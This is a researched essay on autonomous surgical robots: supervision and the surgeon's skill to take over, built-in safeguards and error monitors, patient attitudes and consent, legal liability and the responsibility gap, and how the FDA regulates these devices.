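Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. The same surgeon, who was a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The other patient claims in the lawsuit that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to the system.

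Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and a court order keeps the surgeon's records confidential.

The number of reports per year is about nine times what it was before the AI was added, but this does not establish that the AI made the system more dangerous. The reports have the same limits as the FDA's reports on surgical robots, several can describe the same incident, and the number of operations may have grown a great deal. It is unclear how the AI would have caused the errors. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between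 two points that the doctor chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the displayed position of the instrument, which navigation systems already showed before they had any AI. More generally, Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports about devices on the agency's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

The surgeon, not TruDi, moves the instrument and can stop at any moment, which is more control than the supervisor of an autonomous robot has. If the lawyer's account of the records is correct, that control did not protect the patient, because the surgeon thought the instrument was somewhere else. A supervisor who checks a robot's movements only against the robot's own map has the same problem. She needs another way to locate the tool, such as viewing the tissue directly or touching the tool to a landmark to check the map.

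### Losing the skill to take over

A surgeon who supervises robots operates less by hand. When the robot fails, she has to take over an operation that is already going wrong, using skills she may not have practised for months. Khanna and colleagues call for training in recognising errors and taking over, protocols for converting to surgery by hand, and steps to keep surgeons from losing their manual skills.

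The evidence that doctors lose skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

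The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so if AI was the cause, the doctors may have become less vigilant rather than less skilled. In a supervising surgeon, a loss of vigilance would be just as bad as a loss of skill.

Training with automation does not necessarily make people worse at working without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI, though with so few people, a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference. The Leipzig researchers also trained 21 medical students on the artificial skull, about half of them with the drill that stops itself. After five practice operations,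 all the students drilled without assistance, and nobody in either group injured a critical structure. That is reassuring about learning to drill, but it doesn't show what happens to an experienced surgeon who spends years watching a robot do it.

A more reliable robot makes the problem worse, because the surgeon gets less practice at taking over. In the randomised hip trial, ROBODOC failed so often that its surgeons had plenty of practice. A surgeon who supervises 200 operations a year with a robot that fails once in 400 would take over about once every two years. To stay in practice, she would need to keep doing some operations by hand or rehearse failures on a simulator.

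### Safeguards built into the machine

The case for supervision is strongest when the machine prevents the fastest errors and leaves the slower ones to the surgeon. One way to do this is to limit where the robot can go. The AquaBeam, the waterjet for prostate surgery, cannot operate outside the limits its surgeon sets. A hard limit works even if the surgeon reacts slowly or her attention lapses. But it protects the patient only if she set it in the right place and the tissue has not moved since, so she still has to watch the ultrasound during the cut.

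A force limit can keep a robot from tearing tissue or pushing a drill too hard, but it helps less with a sharp blade or an electric cutter, which can open a blood vessel with very little force. Other automatic safeguards, such as ROBODOC's bone-movement sensor and the cataract laser's suction check, respond to conditions that make the surgical plan unreliable.

Some errors can be recognised only by knowing which step of the task is under way. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes an early monitor for surgeon-controlled robots that identifies what the surgeon is doing, such as pushing a needle through, and checks the movement against a model of errors for that gesture. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing. The average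 reaction window in suturing was 57 milliseconds, which is long enough for an automatic stop but too short for a person to react.

A learned policy can also ask for help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which the human decides when to step in and so must monitor the robot continuously and predict its next move. Asking for help requires an estimate of uncertainty, which engineers can get by training several versions of the policy and measuring how much they disagree about the next movement. Disagreement is a useful sign that the scene is unfamiliar. But the versions usually learn from the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake, in which case the robot would not ask for help.

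False alarms limit all these systems when real errors are rare. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of the dangerous movements but wrongly stops 1 per cent of the safe ones. In 1,000 movements it would stop the robot about 11 times, and only about one of every 12 stops would be for a dangerous movement. A surgeon would soon learn to restart the robot without checking carefully. The frustration in Leipzig suggests that engineers need to reduce false alarms as well as missed errors.

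When ROBODOC failed, surgeons could convert to operating by hand. These conversions are the best evidence from patients that supervision can work, though nobody can tell how many patients would have come to harm without them. But those failures were easy to handle because the machine had stopped and the bone was still in the holder, which gave the surgeon time to think. Surgeons could do much less about the torn tendons, which they found only when they reopened the hips.

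### When supervision is a real safeguard

A supervising surgeon is likely to protect the patient if these conditions hold:

- **There is time to act.** Near a vessel or nerve, either the tool moves slowly enough for a person to stop it, or it stops by itself. The robot waits for approval before any step that nobody can undo.
- **The surgeon has her own view of the patient.** She can check the anatomy and the position of the tool without relying on the map that the robot is following.
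- **Stopping is safe.** The robot can stop at any point without leaving the patient in more danger than before.
- **She can finish the operation.** She does it by hand often enough to be good at it, and the instruments are ready.
- **Most alarms mean something.** Otherwise she will stop investigating them.

Waterjet prostate surgery meets the first three fairly well, because the surgeon watches the cut on live ultrasound and can stop it at any point. It will continue to meet the fourth only if its surgeons still treat enough prostates with the heated loop. A robot sewing bowel by itself would have trouble with the third, because stopping it partway would leave an unfinished join that leaks.

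Hospitals and manufacturers could test supervising surgeons directly by planting faults in simulated operations and counting how many they catch. By the rule of three, catching 30 in a row would be good evidence that they catch more than 90 per cent of faults like those in the test. The faults should come without warning, among many operations in which nothing goes wrong, because a surgeon who knows that a fault is coming will watch much more closely than usual.

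## What do patients accept, and what must they agree to?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement to use an autonomous robot, and most Americans say they would not want one. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports that 59 per cent would not want AI-powered robots used in their own surgery. Becker's ASC's *59% of Americans don't want AI robots used during surgery* adds that Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022, and that 40 per cent would want such a robot (47 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women). The robots could "perform parts of surgery". A majority still considered them an advance for medicine, according to IT-Online, so some people evidently welcome the technology for other patients.

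Opinion may have become less favourable since then. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of Americans polled were open to AI in their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024, though the poll wasn't about surgery.

Patients who have recently had an operation seem more willing. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 of them at one hospital in Tennessee for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*. After hearing about robots that perform some actions without the surgeon's control, 56 per cent were highly willing to have surgery with one. The share fell to 43 or 46 per cent (the paper gives both figures) when the question specified that the robot would control the instruments, and to 14 per cent when it would control decisions that could leave the patient disabled. So patients distinguish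 between a machine that carries out a step and one that makes a grave choice, and the philosophical objection rests on much the same distinction. But about a third supported giving the robot a lot of control over taking their preferences into account, where that objection is strongest.

The 56 per cent comes from only 50 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 70 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the patients contacted took part, and the interviewers described the robots' benefits at the start.

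*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent paper to compare degrees of autonomy. It reports a survey of 1,221 American adults, recruited through a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. Respondents were less favourable to robots that operate "without direct interaction with the surgeon" than to the two other kinds in the survey. The answers date from October 2020, and the paper gives attitude scores rather than the share of respondents who would accept each kind.

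The survey's definitions also don't fit the autonomous machines that hospitals already use well, so it provides little evidence about attitudes toward them. Shen and colleagues described a "semiautonomous" robot as one that guides the surgeon and does nothing independently without the surgeon's input. A bone mill or a waterjet does more than that, but it doesn't fit their description of an autonomous robot well either, because the surgeon approves the plan and watches the cut.

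None of these surveys tested whether people change their minds when they learn how often the robot succeeds. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups descriptions of the same robot with different complication rates. The evidence so far is only correlational. In *Robots for surgeons?*, Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024) found a correlation of 0.78 (where 1 is a perfect match) between people's willingness to have a surgeon operate on them using a robot and how reliable they thought such robots were. Better results would probably persuade some people, but those who already like robots may also be quicker to call them reliable.

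The effect of a supervising surgeon is equally hard to isolate. Everyone Wu and colleagues interviewed expected the surgeon to be in the room, but nobody compared answers about the same robot with and without a surgeon present.

### The belief that today's robots act alone

Many people already think that surgeon-controlled robots are autonomous. Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 21 per cent of 747 respondents believed this. *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 508 residents of the United Arab Emirates, mostly graduates. Although 85 per cent had heard of robotic surgery, only 38 per cent knew that a surgeon sits at a console and works the arms. "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, so the other 62 per cent did not all believe that the robot acts alone. In *Patient Perceptions of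 Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees* (Farrell, Hennessy and colleagues, 2026), 117 Irish patients rated the robot's independence from 0 for full surgeon control to 10 for complete autonomy, and the average was 4.3.

Ethicists can be vague about this too. In *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024) reviewed 66 publications and had planned to pick out the relevant ones by level of autonomy. They had to rely on indirect clues instead, because many authors didn't make clear what kind of machine they were discussing.

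This confusion can make surveys understate support for surgeon-controlled robots, because someone who rejects "robotic surgery" may be rejecting an autonomous machine that nobody has offered. In the Emirates, 55 per cent of people with a limited understanding of the arrangement preferred a traditional surgeon, compared with 42 per cent of those who understood it. But support for the robot was nearly the same in both groups (32 and 35 per cent respectively). Most of the difference arose because more of those who understood the arrangement had no preference.

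Surveys can also overstate support for autonomy. Some of Wu's patients said they would accept a semi-autonomous robot because their earlier robotic surgery had gone well. But a surgeon had controlled that robot, so their good experience is little evidence about a machine that moves by itself.

Many more people consider robotic surgery precise than would choose it. Elhadi and colleagues found that 61 per cent of respondents thought robots more precise than human surgeons, but only 33 per cent preferred robotic surgery, and 31 per cent would decline it even if it were the only treatment available. *Medical students’ perceptions and curriculum preferences for robotic surgery in Oman* reports that 67 per cent of students named precision as an advantage, but fewer than one in ten would have robotic surgery in most or all cases. They may be right that a precise operation isn't always a better one.

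### Which worries would better results answer?

In *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?*, Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues (2023) argue against three reasons why patients might refuse a fully autonomous robot.

Patuzzo and colleagues argue that the robot is part of the medical team. A lead surgeon also decides when to involve human colleagues, they say, so being under someone's direction doesn't make the robot a mere tool. Because it acts intelligently and does the most decisive work on the patient's body, they conclude that it is like a colleague and therefore "in effect, a physician". But being like a colleague in one respect doesn't make the robot like one in every respect. A heart-lung machine does decisive work too, and a physician also has duties to the patient, can explain a decision to her and can refuse to go on. Better results wouldn't make a robot a physician, but a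 patient may not need it to be one if a surgeon she knows remains in charge of her care.

Another worry is that a robot can't feel anything for the patient. Patuzzo and colleagues think that patients often confuse wanting a doctor to feel emotion with wanting to be treated kindly, which a program could do without ever getting angry. They argue that a good surgeon sets emotion aside and works mechanically during the operation, and that a machine with no emotions is therefore the best surgeon.

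An anaesthetised patient gains nothing from a sympathetic expression. Surgeons control their emotions during an operation for the patient's sake, and they can still care about her while doing so. That concern matters when they face unplanned choices, such as whether to spare a nerve. It also matters before surgery. One of Wu's patients recalled that her surgeon's warmth had made her feel confident and safe. A robot that cut better would not provide that reassurance, but a human surgeon could, even if the robot did the cutting.

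The remaining worry is that the robot might do something unforeseen or respond badly to an emergency, and it is the only one that better performance could resolve. Patuzzo and colleagues correctly point out that human surgeons are unpredictable too, but the important comparison is how often each harms patients. They claim that a robot would be safer because of its superior logical and adaptive abilities, but this assumes what trials would have to show.

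A human surgeon on standby could finish the operation if the robot broke down, as surgeons often had to with ROBODOC. If robots proved better at handling complications, Patuzzo and colleagues would regard the standby surgeon as meeting an emotional need for reassurance. Her role would be limited to reassurance if robots did as well alone as with a surgeon present.

### What a patient has to be told

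For consent to be valid, the patient must be able to make the decision, understand what she is agreeing to and choose freely. The surgeon therefore has to explain the operation, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (Chappell and Teven, 2023) applies these requirements to an invented patient, Ms A, who has severe swelling after breast cancer treatment. Her surgeon suggests using an AI-assisted robot to collect tissue from her abdomen for a transplant. She worries that a machine will operate on her at certain points, even with the surgeon in the room.

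Chappell and Teven say the surgeon should tell Ms A when those automated parts occur and what the surgeon will be doing meanwhile. She should also hear what is still unknown, including that nobody can fully explain how the program reaches its decisions. Her alternatives are open surgery and a robot without the AI.

Explaining an existing machine to a patient needn't take long. Before waterjet surgery, a surgeon could say that she will outline the tissue on ultrasound, that the machine will cut inside the outline for about four minutes while she watches, and that she will then stop the bleeding herself. For a learned policy like SRT-H, a surgeon today would have to tell the patient that people will expose the duct and the artery, that a program will then choose the movements to clip and cut them, and that the program has done this on eight organs from dead pigs and never on a person.

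Chappell and Teven suggest that true informed consent might be impossible for a procedure that doctors have little clinical experience with. That seems too strong, because volunteers in early drug trials validly accept unknown risks when researchers are open about them. The German judgment on ROBODOC likewise required doctors to warn of unknown risks.

Wu and colleagues asked their 50 patients what they would need to know before deciding. These are some of the answers:

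| Information | Patients who needed it |
|---|---|
| How the robot will be used in the operation | 98% |
| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that such robots work | 78% |
| Whether the robot's makers will use the patient's data for training | 76% |
| The robot's level of autonomy | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
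| Alternatives to the robot | 74% |
| How many times the robot has done this operation | 70% |

The level of autonomy should probably come lower on a surgeon's list than it does here, because the level depends on which scale is used. A plain account of whether the surgeon or the robot does each step is more informative.

A patient must also be able to choose a human surgeon. Chappell and Teven argue that if Ms A understands that the robot would probably give her a better result but still refuses it, the surgeon should operate in the older way or refer her to someone who can. This works only while enough surgeons keep the skill to operate that way, and Wu's patients feared that surgeons would lose it.

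### Is an undisclosed robot like a ghost surgeon?

In *ghost surgery*, someone other than the agreed surgeon operates without the patient's knowledge. The leading American case is *Perna v. Pirozzi*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1983. A man had agreed to have Dr Pirozzi remove his kidney stones, but two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated instead. The court held that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits battery (unlawful touching), even if the surgeon is skilled and means well. The patient doesn't have to show that the operation injured him.

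If a surgeon has permission to operate but fails to explain a risk, most American states and England treat the failure as negligence, and the patient generally has to prove that it led to harm. If a robot performs part of an operation without the patient's knowledge and everything goes well, she could therefore have a claim for battery but probably not for negligence.

A court would probably hesitate to find battery when a robot carries out an approved plan, because no other surgeon has taken over. The surgeon the patient chose has decided on the cut and is using a machine to make it. The case for battery is stronger if the patient agreed only on condition that the surgeon cut by hand, because the surgeon has then gone beyond the patient's permission. No reported judgment appears to address either situation.

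A learned policy is more like a ghost surgeon than a device that replaces only the surgeon's hand, because it also replaces some of her judgment. One of Wu's patients said of people who seek out a particular doctor, "They want that particular surgeon because of his choices". If a program decides where each clip goes, the patient doesn't get everything she chose that surgeon for. The resemblance is closest when the surgeon leaves the room. But the moral comparison is clearer than the legal one, because the law of ghost surgery developed around substitute people and a robot can't itself commit battery.

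Patients seldom hear who or what does each part of an ordinary operation. Surgeons don't usually discuss which stapler they will use. Hodson, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, notes that teaching hospitals tend not to mention trainees' access to patients' bodies. Patients who sign the standard NHS consent form also accept that no particular person is guaranteed to operate. Eight of the 50 patients in Wu's study didn't know whether their own surgery had involved a robot.

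Staying silent is common practice, but that doesn't prove it is acceptable, and Wu's patients compared disclosing a robot to disclosing a trainee. The NHS form states that whoever operates will have appropriate experience. This refers to a person, so a patient who signs the form has not clearly agreed to be operated on by a machine.

The reply does show that surgeons need some limit on what they disclose. Asking patients whether they want to be told won't set one, because they say yes to nearly everything. In Farrell's survey, 87 per cent wanted to know if a robot was involved. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of US adults surveyed in June considered it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about AI. Even if AI only scheduled appointments, 56 per cent wanted to know, according to *Patients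 want a say over AI in their care* (Becker's Physician Leadership).

A better test is whether the information could change the patient's decision. Few people would refuse an operation because of the brand of stapler, but 59 per cent of Americans say they would not want an AI-driven robot used in theirs. By that test, a surgeon should disclose any step in which a machine cuts, removes or joins tissue by itself, but needn't mention a camera that follows the instruments automatically.

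Disclosure could even lead some patients to choose the robot. Hodson suggests that people who dislike exposing their bodies to trainees might prefer a machine, and that they could ask the hospital to delete the robot's recordings.

### Patients who cannot consent

When an unconscious patient needs urgent surgery, doctors may generally do what is necessary to save her life or prevent serious harm, unless they know that she has refused it. The same rule applies when a robot could operate. But since most people say they would not want an AI-driven robot, a surgeon can't assume that an unconscious patient would accept one when a competent human is available. That assumption is more reasonable if the robot has a clearly better record or no human surgeon can operate in time. A known refusal still counts, even if the surgeon thinks it unwise.

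If there is time, a relative or another legal representative can help to decide, but relatives may guess the patient's wishes wrongly. Some of Wu's patients would give great weight to their family's opinion of a semi-autonomous robot, while others would ignore it. Someone with early dementia could record her own view while she can still form one, so that nobody has to guess.

Anaesthetised patients can't consent, so before the operation the surgeon should get the patient's agreement to finish by hand if the robot fails. She shouldn't switch from operating by hand to using an autonomous robot just because it turns out to be convenient, since the patient can't be asked and may have chosen her for her manual skill.

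Testing a new robot on people who can't consent requires a stronger justification than treating them does. American rules allow some emergency research without consent if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study could benefit them directly. The researchers must also consult the community beforehand. A robot that stopped internal bleeding where no surgeon could arrive in time might qualify, but one that removed gall bladders would not, because surgeons already do that well and nearly all the patients can consent or refuse for themselves.

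## Who answers for an injury, and what do regulators permit?

Suppose a robot running a learned policy is separating a gall bladder from the liver. The surgeon has approved this step and is watching the screen. The blade goes a few millimetres too far and opens an artery. She stops the robot and controls the bleeding, but the patient loses so much blood that his kidneys fail. There appears to be no court judgment on such a case, since no learned policy is known to have cut a human patient. But existing law gives the patient several people to sue.

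### Claims against the surgeon, the hospital and the maker

To win against the surgeon, the patient would normally have to prove negligence, meaning that the surgeon did something a reasonably competent surgeon wouldn't have done and that this caused the injury. For example, she might have used the robot on a badly inflamed gall bladder that it wasn't suited to, or approved the step before the anatomy was clear. If she did everything properly and the blade reached the artery in half a second, the claim is weak because no one could have reacted in time.

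A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of its employees, but many American surgeons are not employees of the hospitals where they operate. The hospital also has its own duties, such as maintaining the robot and deciding which surgeons may use it. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the manufacturer of the da Vinci robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, as well as the surgeon, about its dangers.

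The patient could also sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product. The defect may be in the individual machine, its design or its warnings. In many American states, a patient proves a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. He could point to a robot that moves more slowly near blood vessels, or one that waits for approval before each cut. If the robot failed because someone had adjusted it badly, he might sue whoever maintained it.

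### Accountability, liability and culpability

These claims are only about money, which is one part of what people mean by responsibility. O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues, in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, divide responsibility for autonomous surgical robots into accountability, liability and culpability.

**Accountability** is the capacity to explain what the robot did. One proposal is a device like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store the robot's inputs, internal state and outputs. After the artery injury, the recording could show the camera's images, the movement the policy commanded and when the surgeon pressed stop. It might not show why the policy chose that movement, because a neural network's internal state is a huge set of numbers that are hard to interpret. But the patient may not need to know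 why, since a recording of the robot cutting a plainly visible artery would be strong evidence against the manufacturer.

**Liability** means having to pay for harm. A robot has no money and no legal standing, so only people and companies can be liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" who pay for the damage they cause. O'Sullivan and colleagues object that a company, which is also a legal person, always has human beings behind it, while an autonomous robot does not. They also fear the idea would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Parliament abandoned the proposal in 2020.

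**Culpability** means deserving punishment, which requires either intending a wrong or not taking enough care to avoid one. A robot can do neither, but the people who build or use it can. If engineers knew that the robot's control policy sometimes misidentified arteries as fat and hid this from hospitals, they could be culpable for a resulting injury even though they were not in the operating theatre.

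Product liability often doesn't depend on fault, so the manufacturer can be liable to compensate an injured patient even when nobody is to blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. If a machine has learned its behaviour, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do and its operator may be unable to control it. It then seems unfair to hold any of them responsible for any harm it causes.

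A surgeon-controlled robot leaves no such gap, because the surgeon makes each movement. Neither does a plan-executing robot that follows its plan, because the surgeon approved the cut. A learned policy could more plausibly create one. But if its training stops before it reaches the hospital, as the SRT-H robot's did before its test on pig gallbladders, the manufacturer can test the exact version it sells. A robot that kept learning from each patient would be much closer to what Matthias had in mind.

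O'Sullivan and colleagues don't find the argument convincing. They point out that a robot learns to meet objectives its designers set, and that its body is built for particular tasks. Individual moves by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised experts, but everyone could predict that it would play to win. Similarly, a robot that gives a patient 100 times the right dose of a drug has failed in a foreseeable way. They argue that if a robot were so unpredictable that it hurt people, its unpredictability would be evidence of a defect, for which courts can hold the manufacturer liable.

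This is a good reply about the general kind of harm, because anyone who sells a robot with a blade can foresee that it might cut an artery. It is less convincing about a particular injury. A robot that injured fewer patients than surgeons do would still injure some, and one rare error wouldn't prove that the design was defective. The patient with kidney failure might then find that nobody is liable.

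But in most legal systems, a patient also gets no compensation when a careful surgeon nicks an artery without being negligent. New Zealand compensates patients for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault, and a similar scheme could cover injuries caused by robots.

Injured patients want an explanation as well as money. A patient can ask a human surgeon what she saw and why she cut there. When a learned policy controls the cut, people can answer only for their own decisions. The company can explain how it tested the robot and why it thought the robot was ready, the hospital why it bought one, and the surgeon why she recommended it for this patient and approved that step. That is a lot of human responsibility, and it is enough for most injuries, but there may be no one who can explain the cut itself. This matters little if the robot missed by a few millimetres, but much more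 if it had to choose, for example, whether to sacrifice a nerve.

### The surgeon as a moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that people will blame someone who had very little control. The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

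In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public would treat surgeons this way. In their iRobotSurgeon survey, 2,191 people from 78 countries read five invented cases in which a patient came to harm. For each case, they chose whether the surgeon, the manufacturer, the hospital or someone else was most responsible.

| What happened | Most often blamed |
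|---|---|
| A surgeon operating a robot from another country cuts a major blood vessel | Surgeon, 68% |
| A robotic telescope gives the surgeon the wrong location for a vessel, and the vessel is cut | Manufacturer, 70% |
| A robot misplaces a screw in the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63% |
| A robot plans and performs a hip replacement without technical errors, but the pain gets worse | Surgeon, 46% |
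| A robot makes all the decisions in a cancer operation and cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer, 37% (surgeon 33%, hospital 23%) |

In the cancer case, which Jamjoom and colleagues designed so that the surgeon took no part in the decisions, a third of respondents still blamed the surgeon. The researchers regard this as support for the worry about moral crumple zones. However, respondents had read that a surgeon referred the patient for the robotic operation, so some may have blamed the surgeon for the referral. This would still have been harsh, because they had also read that clinical trials had found the robot's technique better than existing treatments.

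Jamjoom and colleagues also report that, across the last two cases combined, people blamed the surgeon most often. That result comes from the hip case, in which the surgeon had recommended the operation and the robot did nothing technically wrong. When the robot made all the decisions, slightly more people blamed the manufacturer than the surgeon.

Few respondents saw a responsibility gap. Only 308 of the 10,955 answers, about 3 per cent, came with a comment that nobody was responsible. The true share could be higher, because people with this view had to choose "another party" and write it in. The survey also didn't let respondents divide the blame, as courts often do when there are several defendants. The respondents came through social networks or a website that paid them a dollar each, so they don't represent the public of any country.

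The artery injury most resembles the case of the misplaced screw, in which 63 per cent of respondents blamed the manufacturer. That should reassure supervising surgeons a little. But respondents knew that the surgeon had programmed the robot correctly. In a real case the manufacturer might dispute this, and the surgeon might be unable to prove it without a recording.

The law can also push responsibility towards the surgeon. Under the American *learned intermediary* doctrine, a manufacturer that has adequately warned the doctor generally doesn't have to warn the patient too. So a company might write in its manual that the surgeon must watch at all times and be ready to intervene, and cite this in court. The warning would be fair if the surgeon had time to act, but if the robot moved too fast for anyone to stop it, the company would only be using the warning to shift blame to her.

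O'Sullivan and colleagues ask what purpose a human serves, besides taking responsibility, once a robot can operate alone. They suggest that the need for responsibility may be a reason never to remove the human. That reason is sound only if the human can affect what happens. Keeping a surgeon in the room just so that the patient has someone to sue would be unfair to the surgeon and wouldn't make the patient safer.

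### How a robot reaches the American market

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a surgical robot, whether or not the robot is autonomous. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines how much the company has to prove.

| Route | Typical device | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
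| 510(k) clearance | Class II, similar to an existing device | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Suitable controls can manage the risks of this new type of device |
| Premarket approval | Class III | The device itself is safe and effective |

In a 2015 notice, the FDA described robotically-assisted surgical devices as Class II. Lee and colleagues found that it has also treated more autonomous machines as Class II. Of the 49 robots they identified, 44 went through the 510(k) route, including the three most autonomous. The other five, including the AquaBeam waterjet for prostate surgery, went through De Novo. China is stricter and registers even surgeon-controlled robots in its highest-risk class.

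To be "substantially equivalent," a new device must have the same intended use as the older one, which the FDA calls the *predicate*. It must also either use the same technology or use different technology that is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. Once the FDA clears the new device, later devices can use it as their predicate. A De Novo device can also be a predicate, so a company that builds a rival waterjet can compare it with the AquaBeam.

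This allows devices to gain new capabilities through a series of small changes. For example, a robotic arm might hold tissue wherever the surgeon puts it. The next version might adjust its own grip, the one after that might pull tissue aside by itself, and a later one might also place clips. Each differs only slightly from its predicate, but the last does something that the FDA never considered when it cleared the first. Lee and colleagues call this *predicate creep* and note that other researchers have already identified it in surgical robotics. The FDA can prevent it by rejecting the comparison when a new function raises new questions of safety, as placing a clip on a duct surely does.

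In August 2026 Heather Agler, a deputy director of the FDA's office for surgical devices, gave a presentation to military medical researchers. In her slides, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026), she warned that adding autonomy may change a device's classification, so that a Class II device might need premarket approval. She also listed the danger that a machine will complete an error before the user can interrupt it, as happened with the artery. The slides don't specify how much autonomy would change the classification, and they don't bind the agency.

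Premarket approval is much more expensive. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which companies spent an average of $94 million bringing a device to market that way, compared with $31 million for a 510(k) device. They also give 54 months for premarket approval and 10 for a 510(k), but the 54 months are counted from the company's first contact with the FDA and the 10 months from when it filed its application, so the real difference is probably smaller.

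Premarket approval, the stricter route, can also make it harder for injured patients to get compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims against the makers of devices with this approval. Patients can usually still sue the maker of a 510(k) device. A robot with premarket approval would have been tested more thoroughly, but a patient whose artery it cut might have claims only against the surgeon and the hospital. A proposal to put autonomous robots in Class III should therefore include another way to compensate the people they injure.

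### Rules the FDA has not yet written

In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance that, according to Kelly, covers matters such as delays in the controls, instrument motion, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. But Medmarc, an insurer of device companies, reports in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) that the draft excludes autonomous robots, although the agency thinks some of its recommendations may be relevant to them.

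It's unclear whether the draft covers a bone mill. According to Medmarc, it concerns teleoperated systems under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision", and a surgeon supervises a mill without teleoperating it.

The FDA has treated autonomy as a subject for discussion. It scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 to learn from users and manufacturers about the benefits and risks, according to its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). Medmarc adds that the agenda includes basic terminology. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

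Medmarc reports that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which is in the same government department as the FDA, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes from inside the blood vessels. If these robots work, the FDA will have to decide how to assess them. Researchers can test such a robot on patients before it goes on sale, but a study with significant risks needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board.

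Software that changes after it goes on sale poses another difficulty. SAGES (2025), a society of keyhole and endoscopic surgeons, argues that the existing device classes were designed for tools with fixed functions. The FDA lets a company describe future software changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, and then make them without a new application. This would let the maker of a learned policy retrain it without applying each time. The arrangement protects patients only if the tests can detect a new weakness, and no test of ordinary size will detect a rare one.

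### Would an autonomous robot be practising medicine?

The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, and state medical boards license American doctors. A robot that makes medical decisions doesn't fit neatly into this division. Yang and colleagues think that a robot at Level 5 on their scale, and possibly one at Level 4, would be a device that also practises medicine. They suggest that the FDA could certify the design and the medical profession could license the "robotic surgeon".

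At Level 4 a doctor still supervises. If she reviews each important decision, one could say that she is practising medicine and the robot is her instrument. That is no longer true if the robot makes hundreds of decisions that she has no time to consider.

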